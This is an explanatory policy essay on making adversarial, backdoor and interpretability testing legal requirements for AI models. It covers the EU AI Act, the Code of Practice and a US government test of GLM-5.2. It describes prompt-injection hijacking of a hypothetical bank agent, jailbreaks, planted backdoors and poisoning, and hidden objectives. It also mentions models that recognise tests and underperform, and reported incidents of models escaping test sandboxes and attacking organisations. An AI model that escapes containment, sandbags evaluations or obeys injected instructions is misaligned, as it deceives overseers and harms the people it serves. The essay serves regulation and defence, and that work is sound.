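# Adversarial, Backdoor and Interpretability Testing as Legal Requirements for AI Models

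## What the three tests look for and what a legal requirement must specify

Adversarial, backdoor and interpretability testing examine an artificial intelligence (AI) model for problems that an ordinary performance test does not reveal. Adversarial testing looks for inputs that make the model err or break its rules. Backdoor testing looks for behaviour that someone planted during training and that stays dormant until a particular condition occurs. Interpretability testing is an attempt to explain the model's behaviour from what happens inside it. All three started as research topics, and lawmakers and regulators now want to make them legal requirements. The European Union's AI Act already requires some systems to resist attacks, and other governments have passed or are considering rules on testing and outside audits.

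A company that must certify by law that its model has no backdoor needs to know how often its search would find a backdoor if there were one. A researcher can publish a search that found nothing without knowing this rate.

### A bank and a downloaded model

Suppose a bank wants an assistant that answers customers' questions about accounts and loans. Training a large language model from scratch costs too much, so the bank takes an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, inspect and modify. Weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that are set during training and determine how a model behaves. The bank's engineers fine-tune the model, meaning they train it a little further on the bank's own documents and past conversations. They connect it to account records, let it read incoming email, and put it on the bank's website. It is now an agent, which means it can act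 through other software as well as produce text.

Anyone can type anything into the bank's assistant, including adversarial inputs, which are crafted to make a model err or break its rules. The best-known early cases come from image recognition, where small alterations led classifiers to mistake stop signs for speed limit signs, as NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recounts in its March 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. For the bank, the obvious case is a jailbreak, a user input that gets the model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, such as writing a phishing email in the bank's name. In agent hijacking, the attacker hides instructions in material the assistant will read. For example, a fraudster emails the bank a message containing hidden instructions, and the assistant reads it while helping an innocent customer and sends that customer's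 details to the fraudster. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection and traces the weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through a single channel, so nothing in the design marks the email as something to read but not obey.

The usual way to find such inputs is red-teaming, in which testers attack the system by hand or automatically. The results depend heavily on how hard the red team tries. A fixed list of known jailbreaks takes little effort to run and gives comparable scores, but a developer can train against the list. In an adaptive attack, the tester targets a particular model or defence and changes approach as attempts fail. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 300 works in *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* and found that defences tuned to fixed attacks often weaken against adaptive ones. They recommend adaptive red-teaming before any high-risk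 system goes into use.

The bank also has to consider whether anyone who handled the model earlier planted a backdoor in it. A backdoor, or trojan, is behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, which is a word, pattern or situation chosen by the person who planted it. BadNets, a 2017 attack that NIST describes as the first of its kind, stamped a small patch on some training images and changed their labels. The trained classifier then put every image with the patch into the class the attackers had picked. In the bank's assistant, the trigger might be an odd phrase in a message, and the behaviour might be skipping an identity check.

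A backdoor can get in through data poisoning, which means putting chosen examples into training data to change what the model learns. Developers scrape much of their data from the web, and an attacker may be able to buy a domain that a dataset links to and replace its content. The attacker may also be the model's supplier. The bank can't rely on its own fine-tuning to remove a backdoor, since NIST cites some that persisted through a downstream user's fine-tuning and others that persisted through additional safety training. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) advises developers to check for backdoors, especially in models trained on untrusted public data, and warns that a flaw may have no clear fix even after someone finds it.

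Interpretability refers to methods of explaining a model's behaviour from its internal workings: its weights and its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. These methods might reveal a hidden objective, a goal that a model pursues but does not disclose when asked. For example, training might have rewarded the assistant for steering customers towards expensive loans, even though it describes its advice as neutral. Each answer could look reasonable on its own. The bank has all of the model's weights, but they are hard to interpret, and NIST observes that organisations may not be able to audit weights in the way they audit open-source software.

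### What an accuracy score leaves out

Before launch, the bank's engineers will have measured the assistant's accuracy by setting aside several thousand real customer questions, running them through it and counting the right answers. A score of, say, 97 per cent is an average over the questions customers ordinarily ask.

An attacker needs only one input that makes a model misbehave, and can use it repeatedly, however well the model behaves on average. NIST cites a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of an unwanted behaviour, some prompts will bring it out. Training that makes the behaviour rarer improves the average but does not eliminate those prompts.

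Backdoors are designed to escape the score. A trigger has to be rare in normal use, or the attack would spoil the model's ordinary performance and be noticed. If the trigger phrase turns up by chance in one message in ten million, a test set of 10,000 messages has about one chance in a thousand of containing it. Cruder poisoning, meant to wreck a model's performance, does show up in standard accuracy figures. A backdoor can even raise the score. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) points out that randomly splitting one dataset into a training part and a test part can leave the same artefact in both. If someone tampered with the bank's past conversations before the engineers split them, the test part contains tampered answers too, and the assistant scores higher for reproducing them.

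Mukundan and colleagues give a short formal argument that accuracy cannot certify an explanation. Let *o* stand for everything an observer records about a system, including inputs and outputs, and *z* for some hidden attribute or mechanism. Let *p(o)* be the distribution of the records and *q(z | o)* a proposed account of how *z* relates to them. The product *p(o) × q(z | o)* is a joint distribution, and summing it over all values of *z* gives back *p(o)*, whatever *q* is. Infinitely many accounts, some of them incompatible, therefore fit the records equally well. Collecting more records of the same sort does not narrow them down, so choosing among them requires a justified assumption or a new kind of evidence.

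The original concern is with inferences about people, such as an employer who treats a prediction that an applicant will soon leave as a sign of poor diligence, but the algebra holds for any hidden variable. An honest assistant and a backdoored one whose trigger nobody has typed yet can produce identical logs. This is the best argument for looking inside the model, because activations provide a new kind of evidence, though someone still has to justify any interpretation of them.

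### Explaining to a customer and explaining a mechanism

Laws and researchers use "interpretability", "explainability" and "transparency" for two different things. Suppose the bank refuses a loan partly because of the assistant's assessment, and the applicant asks why. She needs an explanation that she can understand and can dispute if it is wrong, such as that her income was too low for the sum or that the records show a missed payment. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) defines explainability in this sense, as whether people who need to interpret, assess or act on an output can understand it.

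An interpretability researcher wants to know which internal computations produced the assessment, and tests an answer by checking whether it predicts what the model will do when someone alters those computations or feeds in a new case. The assistant can generate a fluent, helpful reason that has little to do with how it reached its output, while a correct map of its activations would be useless to the applicant. Only an account of the mechanism is relevant to backdoors and hidden objectives. If a statute requires an interpretable model without specifying which sense it intends, the bank can comply with whichever is cheaper, nearly always the letter to the applicant.

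### What a requirement has to fix

The claim "the bank's assistant is secure" is too vague to test. Owotogbe and colleagues, who reviewed 74 studies and surveyed 128 practitioners, say that a claim about robustness must name the object under assessment, the behaviour it should maintain, the conditions, and the criterion for acceptance. In one of their examples, an image classifier must keep a stated minimum accuracy when the pictures contain random noise of a stated severity. Passing that test does not show that the classifier can handle blur or fog. A testable claim for the bank might be that the assistant, in the version now on the website and with its present tools, discloses account data to an unauthorised person in no more than one of 1,000 attempts by testers who have the model's weights and two weeks to adapt their attacks.

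The phrase about the present version matters because a finding may no longer hold after the system changes. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that behaviour and risk depend on filters, tools, stored instructions and much else around the model, so a modest change to any of these can invalidate a finding even if the weights stay the same. They want audit results to lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold. The weights may also change if the bank saves money by deploying a quantized copy, in which less precise numbers replace the original weights. Researchers have shown that an attacker can prepare a model that looks benign at full precision but turns harmful when someone quantizes it, so the bank needs to test the copy it deploys, not just the one it downloaded.

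A requirement must also say who does the testing. The developer knows the model best but has the most to lose from a bad result. The bank knows how its customers will use it. Brundage and colleagues argue for independent auditors with access to non-public information, because companies that audit themselves have a poor record in other industries. A public authority could also do the testing. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) describes one way to do this when the model's creator is under suspicion. The authority orders a model as a customer would, then compares it with a pool of models that the authority has generated for the purpose.

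What a tester can conclude depends on their access. With black-box access, they can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. White-box access also lets them inspect weights and activations. Owotogbe and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access, which covers materials such as code, documentation, data and the developer's internal results. Black-box access is enough to find a jailbreak, but it is a poor way to find a rare trigger and cannot support claims about mechanism. The bank has complete white-box access but may not be able to see the training data. An outside auditor of a closed commercial model often has neither. Brundage and colleagues propose a four-step scale of assurance in which white-box access to all of a company's models comes only at the third step, which they judged not yet feasible in January 2026. The first step, a few weeks of mostly black-box work on one system,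 was the most that existing practice had reached.

A legal requirement should specify the test method and the pass mark together, because the same model can pass a fixed list of attacks and fail an adaptive one. Finally, it should state the consequence of failure, which drafters may be tempted to leave vague. Mukundan and colleagues propose a document called a Validity Case, in which the institution states its claim, the evidence and the limits of that evidence, and says in advance what will follow if the justification fails: a narrower permitted use, more evidence, withdrawal of the claim, or a review of past decisions. For the bank, a narrower use could mean disconnecting the assistant from payments. An order only to repair the model would be a weak remedy for a backdoor, because nobody may know how to remove it.

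### Duties to test, to disclose and to reach a standard

A law can require a bank to scan a model for backdoors. The bank complies by running a scanner and filing the output, even if the scanner could not have found anything. This duty is the easiest to enforce, but compliance with it reveals the least about whether the model has a backdoor.

A duty to disclose the result leaves a regulator, customers or the public to judge it. Disclosure does some good even when the test is poor, provided that it covers method and access as well as the verdict, because outsiders can then see how poor the test was. Publishing attacks that work has a downside, however. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to company boards and sometimes regulators, and a redacted one to everybody else.

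A duty to reach a set standard is much more demanding. The bank may not launch the assistant unless the test result clears a threshold, and the threshold is meaningful only if the test's error rates are known. Such a duty also gives the bank an incentive to optimise for the test and neglect the risk. A legislature could impose different duties for the three properties, for example by setting a standard for resistance to attack and requiring only disclosure for interpretability. Guidance such as NIST's is voluntary and imposes none of these duties.

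### Error rates, and what a clean result is worth

Two numbers describe how well a backdoor scanner works. The detection rate is the share of compromised models that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean models that it flags. To measure either, testers need models they already know to be compromised or clean, usually because they planted the backdoors themselves.

A scanner that does well in a trial can still raise mostly false alarms in use if backdoors are much rarer there. Suppose a hypothetical scanner has a detection rate of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, and 10 of the 1,000 models the bank might download contain a backdoor. The scanner flags 9 of those 10 but also about 50 of the 990 clean models, so only about 15 per cent of its alarms are right. In a trial where half of the models are compromised, about 95 per cent of the same scanner's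 alarms would be right.

A clean scan lowers the chance that a model has a backdoor from one in 100 to about one in 940, but only if the scanner's 90 per cent detection rate applies to the kind of backdoor the attacker planted. If the scanner misses that kind, the chance stays at about one in 100. An attacker who can obtain the same scanner can check whether it detects the backdoor before uploading the model.

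Anyone can check a working jailbreak or backdoor trigger by typing it in and watching what happens. A scanner's flag is weaker evidence until someone recovers the trigger. A test that finds no flaw proves little. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) makes the corresponding point about dangerous capabilities, which is that a test can establish the minimum a model is able to do but not the maximum. In the paper's example, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5 per cent of the buffer overflow bugs (a common memory error) in a security benchmark. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts.

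Statistics provide only limited assurance. If 300 attacks drawn at random from a large library all fail, the bank can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 1 per cent of the library would succeed. That figure does not limit how often real attackers would succeed, because they do not draw at random from the library. A model with a hidden objective might also recognise a test and behave well for its duration.

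Testing is still useful. NIST notes that testing before deployment can prevent many attacks and make others take more effort than some attackers are willing to make. Barnett and Thiergart also accept that a clean result could be some evidence against human misuse if the testers are better than the attackers at finding attacks, for instance because only the testers have the weights. The bank does not have exclusive access, because it downloaded weights that anyone can download.

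In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose that regulators require developers to state and defend the assumptions behind their tests, and halt development where the defence is inadequate. Under such a rule, the bank would have to state in writing its assumption that any backdoor in its assistant resembles those used to measure the scanner's performance, and explain why it believes this.

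## The EU AI Act: duties on attacks, poisoning and explanation

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties apply in stages. One part regulates AI systems with high-risk uses, such as assessing people for credit or jobs. Another regulates general-purpose models, which are large models that companies use to build many different products. The Act defines a provider as an organisation or person that develops a system or model and puts it on the market, or into service under its own name. A deployer is one that uses a system in its work.

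The bank from the previous section is both provider and deployer of its assistant, since its engineers built the system and its staff rely on it. The company that published the open-weight model is the model's provider. The duty to resist attacks falls mainly on the system's provider. The explicit duty to run adversarial tests falls on the model's provider, and only if the model is very capable.

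### Article 15: attacks on high-risk systems

Article 15(5) requires providers of high-risk systems to make them "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" (the European Commission's *Article 15* gives the full text). The providers' technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks specific to AI: data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components), adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality, and "model flaws".

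The article does not use the word "backdoor", but a backdoor in the bank's downloaded model is clearly model poisoning. The fraudster's email with hidden instructions also fits, because the fraudster exploits a vulnerability to alter the assistant's output. A hidden objective fits less well. If it arose by accident in training, no third party was involved, and only the undefined phrase about model flaws would apply.

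The article imposes a duty to reach a standard that it does not state. The level of robustness and cybersecurity must be "appropriate", the solutions must be appropriate to the circumstances and risks, and the measures against poisoning and adversarial examples apply only where appropriate. The law firm Lewis Silkin sees an element of proportionality here, which makes sense because a system that nobody outside the company can reach needs less protection than one on a public website. But a bank could argue that scanning its model for backdoors is inappropriate because the available scanners are unreliable. The general requirement for resilience has no such qualifier, so the bank would still be answerable if an attack succeeded. This helps little with a dormant backdoor, because an authority would have nothing to notice until somebody used it.

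The duty to test comes from Article 9, on risk management, which requires the provider to test the system before launch against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider chooses in advance. Article 15 does not require any particular test. It adds a duty to disclose only accuracy levels and the metrics behind them, which the instructions for use must declare. A backdoor can leave the declared accuracy unchanged, as the previous section explained.

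Researchers and lawyers also use "robustness" differently. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Nolte and colleagues describe how machine-learning research applies the word both to deliberate attacks and to ordinary changes in the data, such as a shift in the kind of customer who writes in. In Article 15, the fourth paragraph uses "robustness" for errors, faults and inconsistencies, while the fifth covers attackers under cybersecurity. A provider looking for the legal duty that matches "robustness" in a research paper can therefore easily choose the wrong paragraph.

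### Article 55: adversarial testing of the most capable models

Article 55 is the only one of the four provisions that expressly requires adversarial testing. It applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning risk from the most advanced capabilities that could spread widely through the EU market. The Act presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10^25 computing operations. These providers must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols, which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against intrusion.

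The article therefore requires providers to test their models and keep records, and more loosely to act on the results. It does not set a number of attacks to try or an attack success rate above which a model fails. Its purpose clause also limits the required testing to what helps identify and mitigate systemic risks, which includes testing for jailbreaks that help someone make a biological weapon. The model's provider need not look for a jailbreak that gets a bank's assistant to reveal one customer's balance, since that is serious for the bank but hardly a systemic risk.

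### Articles 13 and 86: explanations to deployers and to affected people

Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it to be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it properly. The provider must also supply instructions that cover, among other things, the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity against which it tested the system. The degree of transparency required depends on the use, and the Act provides no scale for measuring it.

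Suppose the bank's assistant scores loan applicants from 0 to 100. A loan officer can interpret the score in the sense of Article 13 if they know what it predicts, which facts affect it most and for which applicants it is unreliable. No one needs to examine the model's activations to provide this information. Because the bank is both provider and deployer, it must give these instructions to its own staff.

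Article 86 gives a person affected by certain decisions the right to request an explanation from the deployer. It covers decisions based on the output of a system from the Act's list of high-risk uses, except critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

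Neither Article 13 nor Article 86 is about interpretability as researchers use the term. The bank can comply with Article 86 by telling a refused applicant that the assistant scored her application, that a loan officer reviewed the score, and that she was refused because of two missed payments. If the assistant had actually lowered her score because of a planted trigger in her message, the bank would have given her a wrong explanation in good faith, and neither article would require it to find out.

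### Methods and access in the Code of Practice

Article 55 is short, and the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) fills in the detail with ten commitments on safety and security for providers of models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary. In July 2026 the EU's legislators wrote in a recital that such codes do not grant a "presumption of conformity", under which regulators would assume that a signatory complies with the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has described that presumption as the reward for signing, but under the code itself, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

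Samwald and colleagues list examples of testing methods: question-and-answer sets, task-based evaluations, benchmarks, red-teaming and other adversarial testing, human uplift studies, model organisms, simulations, and stand-ins for tests that involve classified material. A human uplift study measures how much better people perform a dangerous task with the model's help. A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given a flaw so they can study that flaw. Providers choose the methods that suit the risk, but they must include some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour.

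The appendices are stricter than the list. Evaluations need internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Testers must draw out the model's full abilities at least as well as likely misusers could, and must reduce the chance that the model deceives them by underperforming. They must also check whether safety measures hold up under jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks, in which someone retrains the model to remove its refusals. These demands come close to requiring adaptive attacks.

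Evaluation teams, including outside ones, must get adequate access, information, time and computing power. At least 20 business days is suitable for most evaluations. "As appropriate", access extends to activations, gradients (which show how small changes in the weights or input would alter the output), the model's written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safety measures. This is well beyond the black-box access that outside auditors usually receive. But "as appropriate" qualifies exactly the access that a search for backdoors or hidden objectives would need, and the provider may weigh the security risks of granting it. A provider that offered only a query interface could say that it had considered giving access to activations and found it unnecessary for the risk in question.

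After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable released version and to the least restricted version of that model. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally may not delay publication of findings by more than 30 business days.

### When a provider may skip outside evaluation

A signatory needs independent external evaluators before release unless one of two exceptions applies. The first applies if the signatory searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, but could not appoint anyone qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

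The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. It applies if the provider foresees no materially different way for harm to occur, the new model scores at most slightly higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, and no known difference between the two would materially raise the risk. A reference model has normally been through the code's full assessment, but a model that was on the market before the code's publication in July 2025 also qualifies if the provider knows it well enough and has no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

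For dangerous capabilities, this is a sensible way to save effort, since a weaker model seldom needs the same scrutiny as a stronger one. It works badly for planted behaviour. If someone poisons a successor model's training data without changing its ordinary abilities, the successor matches its predecessor on the benchmarks, and there is no "known" difference because nobody has discovered the poisoning. The provider could then release the model in good faith without an outside evaluation. The code does require a provider that relies on either exception to justify this in the report it sends to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

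### Backdoors and internals in the code

The safety and security chapter does not contain the words "backdoor" or "interpretability", and it covers poisoning in two places. It lists reviewing training data for signs of "data poisoning or tampering" as one of eight optional ways to gather background information about a risk. Its security measures against insiders require signatories to reduce the risk of sabotage by checking training data for signs of tampering, or by an alternative that achieves the same end.

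The second provision is the closest the code comes to requiring a backdoor check, but none of the security commitment applies to a model that is less capable than at least one model with publicly available weights. The bank's supplier may well be exempt, since most open-weight models are weaker than the best one. The check also examines data, so it would not reveal an insider's direct changes to the weights, and it would miss poisoned examples that look ordinary.

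Samwald and colleagues discuss the inner workings of models in passing. They list a lack of explainability among the possible sources of systemic risk, and they mention reasoning traces that represent a model's "inner workings" as one way to make an evaluation more valid. Outside evaluators with access to activations can do interpretability work, but no commitment obliges anyone to do it.

The code's requirements can extend to new methods because evaluations must be at least state of the art, defined as the forefront of research beyond current best practice. If a backdoor scanner or an interpretability method were shown to work on large models, the AI Office could argue that a signatory who ignored it did not meet this standard. That argument would depend on evidence about detection rates, which later sections discuss.

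### Dates after the 2026 amendments, and the missing standards

The duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. Providers of models released before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The rules for high-risk systems were due to follow in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed them a few days before the deadline. Articles 13 and 15 now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. A system on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

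A bank therefore has a reason to launch in November 2027 and change little afterwards. The amending text does not specify whether a new round of fine-tuning or a newly connected payment tool is a significant change of design, although this distinction will matter a great deal.

Article 86 is outside the postponed chapter, and FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Omnibus kept the general application date of 2 August 2026. The right to an explanation therefore formally exists already. But it applies to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed to December 2027. Applicants can probably make little use of the right before then, though a court could disagree.

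The EU postponed the dates mainly because the harmonised standards needed for testing were late. These standards are meant to turn phrases like "appropriate level of robustness" into procedures that an engineer can follow, and a provider who follows a published standard benefits from a presumption of conformity. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them. When the EU moved the dates, it cited the delay in the standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) calls the standards a major challenge in implementing the Act. The Omnibus also orders the Commission to request further standards that would cover the Act and existing product laws together. Article 15(2) offers another way to make the requirements more precise, but it only requires the Commission to "encourage, as appropriate" the development of benchmarks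 and measurement methods.

The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of products with digital components, already provides another way to comply with the cybersecurity part of Article 15. A high-risk AI system that falls under that law and meets its conditions counts as compliant, but a recital limits this to requirements that the manufacturer's declaration covers. How much a regulator can learn about poisoning from the declaration depends on whether anyone drafting it considered AI models.

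### The Commission's powers and the first investigations

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can request information, demand access to a model and order a recall. Article 92 also lets the Commission evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the provider's documents are not enough to judge compliance or if it suspects a systemic risk. Access can include source code. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

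The Omnibus gave the AI Office further powers over AI systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also made the underlying model. The typical case is a chatbot that a model developer runs under its own name. The office can enter premises, order a company to provide access to its systems and explain them, bring in outside auditors, and impose daily penalties on companies that refuse. National authorities still supervise the bank's assistant, because the bank built it on someone else's model.

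The first serious use of the powers over models concerns the safety of testing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reported that its model Claude had reached the internet during security tests and attacked three organisations. An outside testing partner had misconfigured the environment in Anthropic's case, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (December 2026). The code encourages outside evaluation, but this carries its own risks, so the code requires evaluators to have information-security protocols.

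The Commission asked both companies how many incidents occurred, whether they affected European companies, and how each developer changed its risk assessments afterwards. It received their replies on 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* (December 2026) cites people familiar with the matter who expect formal proceedings in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. Neither company has received a fine.

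The companies have a plausible defence. Article 2 of the Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before its release. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that some legal experts think the Act applies only to models already on the market. If they are right, the Act does not cover an accident during a pre-release test, however serious the consequences. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

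The official's position is attractive as policy but stretches the text of the Act. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, which an escape is not. Article 55 supports a better argument, because it requires providers to assess systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its release and use. Bloomberg's sources similarly suggest that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Both companies have also signed the code, which commits them to assess risk continuously, including before release. That commitment is useful evidence of what careful developers consider necessary, though a voluntary code cannot widen the scope of a statute.

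The dispute is relevant to any law that requires tests before release. Even on the companies' reading, the Commission can ask for a model's test record once the model is on the market and penalise a provider that tested too little. But it could not regulate how the tests were run, or any model that a developer only experimented with.

### What the bank and its supplier must each do

If the assistant only answers questions about accounts, it is probably not a high-risk system, and Articles 13, 15 and 86 do not apply to it. If it helps to assess applicants for loans, it probably is, since the National Law Review names credit assessment among the high-risk uses that moved to December 2027. The boundary is not fully settled. The Commission's guidelines on classification were still a draft in July 2026, as Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* noted. Assuming that the assistant does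 assess applicants, the bank must, from 2 December 2027:

- make the assistant resilient to attackers, and decide which measures against poisoned data, a poisoned model and adversarial inputs are appropriate;
- test it before launch against thresholds that the bank has set beforehand;
- declare its accuracy, and write instructions that let loan officers interpret its assessments;
- agree in writing with the model's supplier on the information and technical access it needs;
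- assess its own conformity with the Act, because among the listed uses only biometric systems currently involve an outside assessment body;
- explain the assistant's role, and the main elements of the decision, to a refused applicant who asks.

The supplier's duties depend on how capable its model is and on whether it has signed the code:

- For any general-purpose model inside a high-risk system, it must enter into the written agreement with the bank. The Omnibus makes clear that publishing a general-purpose model under an open-source licence is no way out, and adds a fine for refusing.
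- If the model carries systemic risk, the supplier must also run and document adversarial tests, mitigate the risks it finds, and report serious incidents.
- If it has signed the code as well, it must seek outside evaluators and check its training data for tampering, subject to the exceptions above.

The written agreement is the most promising item for backdoor testing. The bank could use it to ask where the training data came from and who had access to the weights, neither of which it can learn from the downloaded file. But a bank that downloaded a free model may never have contacted its publisher, and a publisher outside Europe with no paying customers there has little reason to negotiate. The bank might be better off paying a supplier that will sign such an agreement.

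A related rule would apply if a company bought a finished chatbot and turned it into a loan assessor. The original provider would then have to hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. A provider can avoid these duties by clearly stating that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, and cautious providers will presumably include that statement in every contract.

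The bank has to take measures against model poisoning where appropriate, and the supplier may have to check its data, but neither has to scan the model's weights for a backdoor. If both take these steps conscientiously and a backdoor survives, it is quite possible that neither has broken the law.

### Whether the duties need numbers

Nolte and colleagues find shortcomings in both Article 15 and Article 55, and offer their analysis to help those writing the standards and measurement methods that the Act lacks. This gap creates a practical difficulty when, for example, two banks test their assistants differently. One spends an afternoon running a public list of jailbreaks, and none succeeds. The other gives skilled testers the model's weights and two weeks, and they break the assistant on 3 of 1,000 attempts. Both banks may call their level of robustness appropriate. The first bank's result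 looks better, and an authority that thought its test inadequate would have no figure in the law to cite.

The code has the same feature at a higher level. Signatories define their own tiers of systemic risk, which must be measurable, and may proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable after adding a safety margin. The provider therefore sets the standard and judges whether it has met it, though the AI Office sees both the standard and the assessment.

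The drafters left numbers out deliberately. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped key performance indicators, with a note not to expect them in the final version, and strengthened the reporting commitments instead. The reasoning is in the final code's recitals, which describe how best to ensure the safety of these models as an "evolving challenge" and call for providers to keep their risk management "future-proof" through regular updates. A threshold fixed in 2025 would have been based on that year's attacks, and developers could have trained their models to pass it. Amending an EU regulation is also slow. The Omnibus, a set of targeted changes that everyone wanted before August 2026, was published in the Official Journal only nine days before that month's deadline.

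This is a good argument against writing a list of attacks, or a maximum success rate on such a list, into the statute, but a much weaker one against specifying how hard the tester must try. The code already specifies an attacker's effort for protecting weights from theft. It defines the standard outside attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million, with no prior access to the company. For tests of a model's behaviour, evaluators must match the misusers relevant to the risk, but each provider decides who those are. Specifying the testers' team size, time and level of access in the same way would let an authority tell the two banks apart, and the description would not go out of date when someone invents a new jailbreak.

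## The US government's test of GLM-5.2: measuring resistance to adversarial attacks

Some government testers already record how much effort their attacks on a model took to succeed. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a NIST unit that tests AI models for the US government, examined GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. CAISI (2026) finished the assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released, and about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. The bank in the earlier example might well have downloaded it.

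According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model's weights and ran them on its own servers, so it did not need Z.ai's cooperation. It used a quantized (lower-precision) copy because Z.ai seems to serve that version to users, and checked the copy by reproducing two of Z.ai's published capability scores. Those scores don't measure resistance to attacks, so a bank that runs the model at full precision can't assume that it resists attacks as well as the quantized copy does.

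The American comparison models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and three versions of Anthropic's Opus, ran with their makers' filters, as the public gets them. GLM-5.2 and the other Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, ran without added filters, as a company hosting them itself would get them. The comparison therefore measures each product's resistance to attack as delivered, without separating the effect of the model's training from that of any filters around it.

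### The hijacking test

CAISI's hijacking benchmark, HijackEval, is private. The model acts as an office assistant in a simulated workspace with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. The testers hide an attack in this material, give the model an ordinary task, and record whether it carries out the attacker's task.

For the first version of the test, CAISI collected 31 attacks from public sources and combined them with four attacker tasks and three routes of entry (an email, a calendar event or a document), which makes 12 combinations of task and route. For each model and each combination, the testers tried the attacks on a development set of scenarios, picked the most successful one, and measured its success rate on a separate test set. An average over all 31 attacks would understate the danger, because a real attacker would also choose the best one available. The separate test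 set is needed because one of the 31 attacks may do well on a few scenarios by luck, and scoring it on those same scenarios would make the model look weaker than it is.

None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2, but the second version of the test, which used adaptive attacks, found weaknesses. An automated red-teaming system searched for attacks tailored to each model, and CAISI plotted the success rate of the best attack so far against the number of candidates tried. CAISI ran the search five times per model and reported the median and the spread. GLM-5.2 withstood more candidates than the other open-weight models and fewer than the closed American ones.

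The adaptive test covered only one attacker task and one route of entry, and the ranking might differ for other tasks or routes. A curve of this kind is still more useful to a regulator than a single percentage. With it, a regulator could distinguish the two banks in the previous section, whose tests differed mainly in effort.

### The jailbreak tests

CAISI also measured how readily GLM-5.2 helps a user who wants to do harm. Its cyber test has 30 requests, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. The testers sent each request first without a jailbreak and then with a public one, again choosing the most effective jailbreak for each model, this time from a set of 30. An automated grader judged whether the model had fully complied. A second score counted the relevant details in the answer, since a model can comply without producing anything useful.

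GLM-5.2 refused most of the cyber requests, with or without a jailbreak, and the best jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed. It did worse on sensitive biology questions. It answered more of them than the American models did, and in more detail, but it answered fewer than the other Chinese models.

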